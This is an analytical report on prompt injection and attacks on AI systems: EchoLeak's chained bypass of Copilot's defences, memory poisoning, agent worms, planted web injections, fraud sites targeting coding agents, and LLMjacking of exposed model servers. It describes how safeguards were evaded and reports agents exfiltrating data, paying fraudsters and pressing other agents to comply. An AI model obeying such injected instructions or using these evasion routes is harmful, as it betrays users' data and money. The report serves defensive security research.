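The attack began with an email to an employee from outside the company. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, so Aim Labs worded the email as if its instructions were meant for the employee. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so that Copilot wouldn't reveal the source. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant. Copilot then retrieved the email and put it into the context window along with internal documents.

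If the model followed the instructions, it picked out sensitive details from the context window and put them in a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common format. The employee still had to click the link for the attacker to receive anything. The researchers then removed the need for a click by having Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's browser or email program would try to load automatically.

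The remaining defence was that Copilot's interface could load images only from approved domains, which did not include the attacker's. But the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from other addresses on request, so the image address pointed to that service, which passed the request and the stolen details to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that the email matched, but that is a weak obstacle in a company where people use Copilot every day. Each of Microsoft's defences worked on the cases its designers had expected, and the attack combined exceptions to all of them.

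Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously, and that customers did not have to do anything to get the fix.

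No customers are known to have been harmed. Microsoft was in the best position to look for signs of an attack because it ran the service, but outsiders can't check its findings. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit and the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system. The product was real, but the only people known to have used the exploit are the researchers who found it. Willison's list also includes earlier leaks from other products, so what was mainly new about EchoLeak was that the victim didn't have to click anything.

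A related demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can search a user's Gmail and browse the web. A crafted email led the agent to find sensitive messages and then visit a web address that included the text of those messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that this visit came from the servers running the agent, not the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own computers might see nothing. The researchers who demonstrated ShadowLeak reported that it worked every time in their controlled tests.

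### A warning that came too late

Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to their email. In 2026, Salt Labs, a security research group, tested its Gmail connection by sending an email with a hidden prompt. Manus recognised the prompt as malicious and warned the user, but Salt Labs concluded that the agent had begun to follow the instructions before a separate safeguard interrupted it.

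They then looked for a prompt that the safeguard would recognise too late. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, they tried several encodings before succeeding with an unusual way of writing JavaScript code. Manus apparently decoded the text to display its contents. This ran the hidden code on the agent's server, and Manus warned the user only afterwards.

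In this case, processing the email was enough to cause the damage. A test that only checked whether Manus warned its users would have recorded a successful defence. The researchers used harmless code, so their demonstration showed that a stranger's email could run code on the server, but not that it could steal a user's files. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

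Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier demonstration against Manus, in which injected text led the agent to open its internal code editor to the internet and give the attacker the password. The agent had a tool for making internal services public and could use it without human approval.

### Memory and delayed harm

Manus and Copilot acted on the injected text while it was in the context window, but an agent with a memory can act on it weeks later. Suppose the stranger's email leads Maya's assistant to save a note that one of her suppliers has changed banks. She sees an ordinary summary and deletes the email. The next month she asks where to send a payment, and the software loads the note into the context window as an established fact. The assistant gives her the wrong answer, and by then little connects it to the email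 that caused it.

This is called memory poisoning, and it was another of the July demonstrations that Constantin described. The original report, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), considered an attacker who can send one email and gets no feedback. The attack succeeded only if the agent saved a false memory, gave no sign of this in its reply, and acted on the memory when a relevant question came up in a new session.

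To write these emails, they built an imitation of a personal agent and trained a language model against it, rewarding the model when the imitation agent saved the false memory and revealed nothing to the user. They named the method MemGhost and tested its emails on 56 cases held out from training, using a real mail server. The agent read the mail either in the background on a schedule or in the foreground when a user asked it to.

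| Model running the agent | Full success, background | Full success, foreground |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Five hand-written attacks, including overrides and faked completions, never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The MemGhost emails succeeded, and they also worked on agent software that differed from the imitation. Their background success rates were 80.4% on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes.

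The attack succeeded less often in the foreground with every model, mainly because the agent was more likely to reveal some sign of it in its reply. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of foreground cases, but it tended to print its reasoning where the user could read it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that works quietly and gives short answers, which most users would prefer, also makes this attack harder to notice.

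These rates depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. Zhang and colleagues assumed that users don't inspect the agent's memory or see its tool requests, which is probably true of most people but not of every company. They also chose the later question to bring up the false memory, whereas a real attacker has to wait for someone to ask it. The agents resisted more often when the memory contained dangerous security advice, which they sometimes saved but then declined to apply. Newer models have since been released, and they may do better or worse.

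### How an injection spreads between agents

Maya's assistant can write to other people, some of whom have their own assistants. If the injected text leads her assistant to copy that text into its messages, the assistants that read them may copy it too. A program that copies itself from one computer to the next is called a worm, and in 2024 researchers built one that spreads between AI email assistants. They called it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing that this kind of spread is feasible, and a later experiment, Prompt Infection, with extending it to models that exchange messages directly.

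If each agent hijacked by a worm sends the text to n others, and each of them follows it with probability p, then one infection causes np new ones on average. The worm grows while np is above 1 and dies out when it is below. At p = 0.5%, each hijacked agent would have to reach more than 200 others for the worm to grow, which is a lot for one person's email. But p could be much higher within a company that gives all its staff the same assistant, because a text that has hijacked one agent tends to work on others with the same model.

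In newer tests, the infection lasts longer. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a message leads an agent to change its own configuration file, which the software loads into the system prompt at the start of every session. The attacker's text then has the same authority as a developer's instruction. The infected agent adds the full text to its messages in shared channels, and if another agent hesitates, the infected agent sends it more reasons to comply. Each new target may therefore face several attempts, which raises the chance of infection, p.

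Files can also carry an infection. The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* spreads between agent software from different makers through files that the agents load automatically, and it survives a restart. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies spread through shared documents. Its logs show that the agents checked text from the attacker's server against their own memory before using it. The text passed because that memory was already infected.

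All of these experiments took place in test environments. Zenity came closer to everyday use in research it presented in August 2026, when it asked the Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the sign-up page led Atlas to open the user's WhatsApp account and send every contact a message inviting them to sign up too. The attack would spread further only if a contact also asked a vulnerable agent to sign up, though Gulf News describes it as spreading outward from one user. OpenAI received Zenity's report in January and said it had since strengthened Atlas's protections.

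### Hidden instructions in real phishing

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, from EchoLeak to the WhatsApp message. There is much less evidence that criminals do the same, but *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain that helped it past filters. It contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant and, for the human reader, a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen credentials or malware.

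The hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, which might lead someone who had ignored it to go back and open it. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no case in which an assistant followed the text. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions to add a false priority action to the summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. That is close to what could happen to Maya, though there is no report of anyone losing money.

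Both emails could do harm only if a person opened the attachment or sent the payment. The attacker needed the assistant only to write a misleading summary. The phishing email could also work on someone without an assistant, so the hidden text was an easy addition to a fraud that criminals already knew how to run.

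## What instructions have been planted on the open web

Anyone can download public web pages and search them for text addressed to AI systems, whereas outsiders can't count the emails with injected instructions that reach private inboxes. Two research teams each searched more than a billion pages in 2026, and several security companies have described individual sites that contain such text. Most of the text they found was crude, and much of it came from site owners who didn't want AI systems to use their pages. None of these teams or companies documented a victim who lost money.

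### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a named site or part of one, such as a shop's main site or its separate help pages. The data came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases. They collected known injection wordings from papers, blog posts and published attacks, then swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 phrases. The search returned 27,860 matches, but many were in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked by hand whether the text was an instruction to an AI system or a discussion of one. Fewer than half of the matches passed. The reviewers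 accepted matches in technical headers without this check, because such phrases are very unlikely to appear there by accident.

This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. An agent that read 20 random pages a day would meet one of these pages about every 17 years. But agents don't read at random, and rates varied between sites. They were lower on the 10,000 most popular sites and highest on those ranked between 100,000th and millionth. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, even among some of the more popular sites, while banking and air travel sites had low rates. An agent that compares job adverts or little-known shops probably meets injections more often than one that reads random pages.

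Khodayari and colleagues also searched Shodan and Censys, two services that scan the internet for reachable servers. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They searched these services only for matching pages, so the larger total helps to describe injections but not to estimate how common they are.

### What the text is meant to do

Reviewers sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent aim. They could give one injection several labels, so the shares below add up to about 132%.

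| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of all injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 57.8% | Instructions to produce random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 26.6% | Bans on training with the page or reusing personal details |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1% | Instructions to include a telltale phrase in a reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | A new task with no evident purpose |
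| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 9.9% | Instructions to praise a product or cite the page |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | Requests for the system prompt or access keys |

Khodayari and colleagues classed disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap. One injection they list under data protection is an instruction to return random numbers, followed by a claim that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. Whoever wrote it evidently wanted to deter scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) or to spoil what they collected. Counting every disruptive injection as an attack would therefore greatly overstate the number of attackers.

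Instructions meant to identify bots are often defensive too. Some job adverts contain an instruction for AI assistants to begin the application with a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it. A smaller group of 598 injections were traps to make an agent contact an outside address. One required the agent to send its model name and the answer to a sum, which would show the site owner that a language model had read and followed the text.

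Of the 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputation, 1,040 promoted content or products and 48 promoted a job candidate. The 13 attempts at data theft came from 10 hosts. Some look like jokes, such as a request for an email containing a copy of the model's prompt data and a limerick about cheese.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% came from people who posted material such as job adverts on someone else's platform, and 1.8% came from comments and other user posts. This last group shows that a stranger can reach an agent through a site whose owner has done nothing wrong.

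### Why so few wordings account for so many cases

The 15,387 injections reduce to 363 templates, each a group of texts with nearly the same wording, and 54 of these templates account for 95% of cases. Much of the repetition arises because a site owner who adds one line to a page layout creates an injection on every page that uses it, not because attackers share a toolkit. Five of the ten most widespread templates each appeared on only one or two hosts, yet together they account for 4,274 injections, more than a quarter of the total.

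Another template, an instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared 1,023 times across 1,018 hosts. A header field called X-LLM was used in almost exactly the same number of injections and hosts, which suggests that these were the same cases and that one operator or piece of software was responsible for most of them. If so, that source accounts for about half of the hosts in the dataset. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. People may have copied it from one another, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination.

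### Where the text sits and how long it stays

About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display. The most common place was the HTTP header, technical information that a server sends before the page. Headers held 7,887 injections, mostly in fields that site owners had made up, such as X-AI. Others were in comments in the page's code or in structured data, which describes a page's contents to search engines.

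The remaining 30% were in ordinary page elements, and the researchers loaded those pages in a browser in January 2026 to check whether visitors could see the text. Where the text was still there, formatting hid it 92% of the time, for example by matching its colour to the background. In total, 87% of the injections were invisible to human readers. Hiding the text doesn't prove bad intent, because a site owner who wants to address only machines also has good reason to hide it from visitors.

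Text that human readers cannot see may not reach the model either. Software that converts a web page to plain text normally leaves out the header, so an agent using it would never receive an instruction placed there. More than half of the injections may therefore have no effect on many agents, even if the models readily follow instructions.

To find out how long injections last, Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with archived copies, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. They call the injections highly durable, but their sample included only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it missed every page that had lost one before then. Their browser check found that 34% of the injections in page elements had disappeared by January 2026,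 some because a job advert had expired or a form had changed. Injections built into a whole site probably last for years, longer than those in individual listings.

### Do models follow it?

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections they found would work. They sampled 100 with different wordings, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise it. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, the page's code, the server's full response including headers, and a structured outline of what a browser would display. This gave 5,200 trials, and people read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

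The models did so in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate varied greatly with the form of the page. Averaged over all the models, it was 3.9% on plain text, 1.1% on each of the page's code and the structured outline, and 0.2% on the full response. Plain text removes the clues that a sentence was hidden, so the model may take the sentence for an ordinary part of the page.

The paper contrasts a peak rate of 8% for following injections in plain text with 0.2–1.1% when the model also receives the page's structure. This comparison exaggerates the effect of structure, because the 8% covers only the three smallest models while the lower figures cover all 13. Errors also partly explain the low rates on longer inputs. About a fifth of trials with the page's code and a quarter of those with the full response ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model, and these failed trials don't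 show that the model resisted the injection.

Small models accounted for 50 of the 81 successful injections. The two closed models, whose makers do not release them for others to run, followed an injection in 5 of 800 trials and pointed one out in about a quarter of them. In six cases across all the models, a model warned about the injection and then followed it anyway, once by switching to German.

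These results provide little evidence about the most capable agents. Of the models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was close to the frontier, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The test included no Claude or Gemini model. The other closed model was ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini. The small models were Llama 3.1 8B, LFM-2 2.6B and Qwen3.5 0.8B; the medium ones were Step-3.5-Flash, Mistral Small and three larger versions of Qwen3.5; and the large ones were GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B. None of the models had tools, so the test can't show whether a model that ignores an injection while summarizing would also ignore one while making a purchase.

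The wording of the injections probably also kept the rates low. About 99% were direct attempts to replace the model's task, a familiar style that newer models have had many chances to learn to resist. The people who wrote the injections, unlike participants in the public competitions, usually could not see whether they had worked.

### Google's scan and the question of growth

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2–3 billion pages each. Its researchers also began with common injection phrases. They then used the Gemini model to check whether each match looked out of place in its document, and people reviewed the results.

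Google found a similar mixture of planted instructions. Some site owners had written pranks, such as a hidden instruction to change the tone of a reply. Others wanted AI summaries to include helpful context, or wanted assistants to recommend their business. One tried to trap AI readers by directing them to a page that sends text endlessly. Google also found a small number of attempts at data theft, including one by a site author who was plainly running an experiment, and several commands to delete the user's files, which it thought unlikely to work. It saw few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers were not yet using the methods researchers published in 2025 at scale.

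Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year. But Google did not publish the number of injections, and a rise from 50 to 66 would mean much less than one from 5,000 to 6,600. The increase could also come from a few large sites, as many of the injections in the other study did. The increase is weak evidence that more people are trying to attack agents, and it does not show whether they are getting better at it.

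### Sites built for fraud

Security companies have found more worrying cases. Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler have good access to malicious sites, but they also have a commercial reason to make the threat sound serious. All three sell products meant to block these attacks and advertise them in their reports.

In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, described a page that sold "military glasses" using a fake discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 hidden injections meant to make an AI system that reviews adverts approve it. The page's author had tried many ways of hiding the text, including zero-sized letters, several languages, and encoded text that a script decoded only after the page had loaded. The number of methods suggests that the author didn't know which would work. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of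 its kind, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past an ad checker in real use. As with the phishing emails that Barracuda analysed, the fraud still depended on a person, in this case to buy the glasses.

Unit 42 described 12 further cases, with aims ranging from a glowing spa review to a $5,000 payment. Of all the injections it detected, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. Destructive commands made up only about 1% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' dataset. The figures probably differ because a security company sees a different selection of pages, so neither represents the web as a whole. Unit 42's report also opens with a note asking AI agents not to follow the commands it describes, which a careless keyword search might count as an injection.

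Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten cases that Forcepoint found on live sites. One gives complete steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal, another directs agents to a donation page, and a third is a command to delete files, written in text that visitors can see. Sewani calls the people behind all ten "attackers", which seems too strong for several. One wanted AI summaries to credit him by name and repeat the word "cows". Another wanted assistants to refuse questions about his copyrighted page and offer a poem about corn instead. A payload that supposedly steals an access key includes a request not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so it may have been part of a game.

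Sewani also argues that the shared wording across sites is evidence of organised tooling, though copying would explain it just as well. He describes hidden text that redirects users to another site as one of the most widely deployed patterns, but Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 such injections on a single host. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and concluded that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

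The best evidence of an organised effort comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), which describes a site that posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software. Its owner had filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would be likely to find it. Hidden text presented buying a $3 licence key as the routine solution to an error message, with a card payment link and instructions for sending about the same value in cryptocurrency. A buyer would receive a fake key. The page offered human visitors the same purchase, so the fraud didn't depend on agents alone. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site.

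Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it against the site with 26 models in a closed environment. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and its instructions encouraged it to act independently, so a more cautious product might have stopped the payment. Still, a summarising test isn't enough, because a model that would ignore an obvious override can still make a payment that looks like a step in the user's task.

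A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present itself as the authoritative source. None of the models accepted the fake when they were also given the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. However, someone who asks an agent to find the right website may not have the real one to give it.

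Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", although they come from its own test agent. The wallet named on the payment site had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small sum the site requested. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low price may have been deliberate, since $1–5 is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit. Card payments leave no public record, so it's impossible to tell from the wallet whether anyone paid. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report contains no confirmed loss.

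The companies' cases also overlap. The same $5,000 PayPal instruction appears in the Unit 42 and Forcepoint reports, and a site selling running shoes that Unit 42 listed in March is one of the ten in the campaign Zscaler reported. Adding the reports together would count some attackers twice.

### What a web search cannot find

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Both large scans used Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Google said it would cover social media in a separate study. Neither scan could find injections in emails, private documents or company chat, where an agent is also more likely to have something worth stealing. Nor could either scan detect text inside images or injections that a site shows to AI agents but not to ordinary crawlers.

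Searching for known phrases also tends to bias the results toward injections that resemble those phrases. Many of the 3,963 phrases were variations on telling a model to disregard its instructions, so it is not surprising that 99% of the injections did this. A skilled attacker would avoid such wording. The EchoLeak email, for instance, read like a message to an employee, so a search for override phrases might well have missed it. Finding only 13 attempts at data theft is therefore good evidence that crude attempts are rare on public pages, but not that careful ones are.

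A scan also can't show whether any agent read or followed the planted instructions it finds. That would require records from the companies that run agents, or a victim who noticed a loss and traced it to a page. A user whose agent made a $3 payment while fixing a coding error might have no reason to check.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals who can't write injections may soon be able to rent tools that write them. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising such tools, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint sells email security, so it too has a commercial interest in the threat. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, but a search of the public web could find only the web pages.

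The email tool adds instructions in white text on a white background. The calendar tool puts them in a meeting's agenda, and the invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would then read the instructions without the victim doing anything. In Proofpoint's example, the instructions were to upload financial data and then delete the prompt, which would remove some of the evidence. Sellers also plan to put injections in adverts, which could reach an agent through a page whose owner was not involved.

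Some of the products may not work. The PDF tool's instruction to send out every spreadsheet is in a part of the file that an agent might never read, and Proofpoint considers the instruction's effect debatable. An antivirus check found nothing wrong with the file, but the file contained no malicious code for it to detect.

Proofpoint has not seen criminals use these methods regularly or at large scale. It suspects they have little reason to change while deceiving people directly still works so well.

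## How exposed AI servers are found and broken into

An attacker can break into an AI server without deceiving a person, and often without deceiving the model. Many companies and hobbyists run models or AI gateways on their own machines. Some leave these servers open to anyone on the internet, usually by accident, and strangers tend to find them quickly.

### Why these servers are easy to find

A computer on the internet sorts incoming connections by port, a number that identifies the program meant to receive them. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine, uses port 11434 by default. An attacker looking for Ollama servers can therefore try that port on millions of addresses, or look up the results of existing scans in Shodan or Censys.

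Many of these servers also don't require a password. Ollama has no built-in password check because, by default, it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to other computers, and someone who does this to share a model with colleagues may not realise that strangers can now use it too. The research group Zenity Labs compared the defaults of four products, including LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway; LangServe, which turns applications built with the LangChain toolkit into web services; and OpenClaw, a personal agent.

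| Software | Usual port | Accepts outside connections by default | Requires a key by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 11434 | No | No |
| LiteLLM | 4000 | Yes | No, the operator has to set this up |
| LangServe | 8000 | No | No, for some of its addresses |
| OpenClaw | 18789 | No | Yes |

A model server will also return information about itself to anyone who sends the right request. Legitimate applications need to know which models are available, so a standard request returns the list, and another may return the software's version. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports that over 48% of these servers advertised that their models could use tools. A model can support tools without anyone having connected a dangerous one to it, so the number with dangerous tools connected may be lower.

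The number of exposed servers is very uncertain. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted about 10,600 Ollama services after excluding machines that offered more than 45 services each, which looked like decoys. A scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found 7,675, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*. The counts differ presumably because they cover different periods and treat decoys differently.

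### From a greeting to a break-in

Suppose a design firm has left an Ollama server open to the internet. An attacker's program connects to Ollama's default port and sends the word "hi". If a model replies, the attacker knows that the server works and accepts requests without a login.

Next, the program reads the list of models or asks the model what it is called. A large or uncensored model is worth more, so the attacker may use the answer to decide whether to continue. The program may then test what the model can do by asking it to do a sum or list files, or by trying to extract its system prompt. If the server asks for a key, the program can try default keys that careless operators leave in place. One machine in Zenity Labs' data tried 40 keys.

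Up to this point, the attacker may have done only what an ordinary user could do. They can now run their own work on the model or sell access to it. They can also look for a flaw in the surrounding software that lets them run commands on the machine itself, which would give them its files and stored keys.

### What the decoys recorded

Most evidence about these attacks comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to record what attackers do. Nobody has an ordinary reason to contact a honeypot, so almost all of its traffic comes from people or programs looking for servers.

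GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning of the internet, recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. The senders tried at least 73 model endpoints, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other large developers, and kept their messages deliberately dull. The most common was "hi", and others asked how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise thinks the senders were looking for misconfigured gateways that would let them use paid models. It also thinks they were professionals building a list of targets, partly because both addresses had long been used to attack other software.

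The other campaign in GreyNoise's data tried to make servers contact an outside address, which would confirm a particular kind of flaw. It used 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint, so the senders probably shared a tool. GreyNoise believes they were security researchers or bug hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, although the scale and Christmas timing suggested they were stretching the rules. A count of "attack sessions" can therefore include people who meant no harm.

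Zenity Labs ran decoys of the four products in the table on several cloud providers from 22 February to 3 June 2026. The decoys received about 60,000 requests to check whether a server was working, from 235 addresses, and about 31,000 requests for the list of models, from about 1,000 addresses. Only 446 requests were for a model to identify itself.

A few machines can also account for most of these totals. One sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models, and another sent about 23,000 greetings across 31 models. If Zenity Labs counted these greetings among the 60,000 checks, as their content suggests, two machines sent nearly three-quarters of the checks. The 1,000 addresses that read model lists are better evidence of widespread interest, though one attacker can use many addresses.

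Zenity Labs concludes that the activity points to a broad malicious campaign, citing its volume and that security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. That seems a little too confident, because none of these requests exploited a flaw, researchers also scan at high volume, and an address can be flagged just for scanning.

### Injections sent without seeing the answer

Other attackers went further. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes attacks on decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building agents. Wiz doesn't give the number of attacks, so the report is better evidence of how attackers work than of how often they attack.

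One method, which Wiz calls blind prompt injection, combines the two kinds of attack on AI systems. The attacker sends an agent a prompt meant to make it run a command on its server. Because the attacker may never see the agent's reply, the command makes the server look up a web address that the attacker controls. Each server gets a slightly different address, so the lookups show which servers ran the command. An attacker can send such prompts to thousands of agents and return only to those whose servers made the lookup.

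Once a server had responded, attackers fetched further commands from a public text-sharing site, which kept those commands out of the application's logs. The successful sessions ended with the attackers installing a cryptocurrency miner.

Wiz recorded the commands but not the prompts, so it reconstructed a likely prompt from published examples and the order in which programs had started on the server. The evidence for the mining is therefore stronger than for prompt injection, and some of the commands could have reached the server another way. Even if Wiz is right, the agent was on a decoy set up to be attacked, so its behavior is little evidence of how often a company's agent would follow injected instructions.

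### What an intruder gains

Stolen access to a model is valuable because good models are expensive to run. In *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) gives that name to the unauthorised use of models through stolen credentials or exposed servers, and dates the first reports to May 2024. Early attackers mostly stole cloud credentials and checked which models they could reach, but by early 2026 some were running LLMjacking as a business.

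*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a business that finds exposed AI servers and sells access to them. The authors' employer, Pillar Security, ran a decoy for 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026 and recorded 35,000 attack sessions from several groups. First, a network of bots scanned for open servers. On average, two to eight hours later, machines linked to a website called silver.inc tried placeholder keys, listed the available models and tested the quality of their answers. The website, whose operator went by "Hecker", offered access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

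In a longer version of the report, Cohen and Fogel give the network address of the machine that did the testing. The same address was one of two behind the eleven-day probe that GreyNoise recorded, and it accounted for 30,514 sessions. The two accounts support each other because both companies saw the same machine doing similar things, but they also partly describe the same operation. The evidence linking the testing to the sales is mainly shared infrastructure and timing.

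The victim's loss depends on what the server holds. The owner of a home computer running a free model pays for extra electricity and has a slower machine. If a company's gateway holds keys to paid models, the company is billed for the attacker's use of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says a business can run up $100,000 in minutes.

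Gateways are especially useful to thieves because one server may hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a company's cloud account. Wiz saw attackers on LiteLLM decoys read the master key from the running program's memory. They had apparently learned that it wasn't stored in a file. An attacker who copies a key can use it until someone cancels it, even if the owner closes the server to outsiders.

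A server's computing power is also valuable to attackers. Besides the mining that Wiz recorded, Akamai found a program on its Ollama decoy that could install a cryptocurrency miner and give the attacker lasting control of the machine. Attackers can also use a hijacked model to attack someone else. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reports that some attackers connected ready-made hacking agents to exposed models, in one case to attack a live website. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes an agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

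Attackers can also use an AI server to reach the systems connected to it. By late January 2026, 60% of the traffic to Pillar's decoy came from a separate campaign to find servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Such a server may be able to read a company's files or query its databases. Cohen and Fogel think the people behind it were preparing to move into internal networks, but they recorded only the search for servers. They found no confirmed connection between this campaign and silver.inc.

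### How soon attackers used LiteLLM's flaws

In 2026, attackers exploited several flaws in LiteLLM soon after they became public. The best-documented one was an SQL injection. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the flaw was in the step that checks callers' keys, so someone without a key could read the credentials stored in the database. LiteLLM fixed it with a parameterised query.

*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that decoys run by the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw on 26 April, 36 hours and 7 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's global database of security advisories. Clark's headline also uses this figure, but the attackers may have been slower than it suggests, because LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own GitHub page on 20 April, more than five days before the attempt.

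The attacker immediately targeted the three database tables that hold keys and other secrets. When one table name failed, the attacker retried it with LiteLLM's unusual capitalisation, so the attacker, or whoever wrote the tool, had probably studied the program's database. The last request was a crude catch-all, which Clark thinks was an automated tool reaching the end of its list. Nobody then tried to use a stolen key, and Sysdig did not confirm that anyone had lost data. On 8 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and set a deadline of 11 May for action.

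A second flaw was in LiteLLM's feature for testing connections to MCP servers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that anyone with a valid key could make LiteLLM run any command by including it in the test request. The security company Horizon3.ai then showed that an attacker could do this without a key by also exploiting a flaw in Starlette, a package LiteLLM uses to handle web requests.

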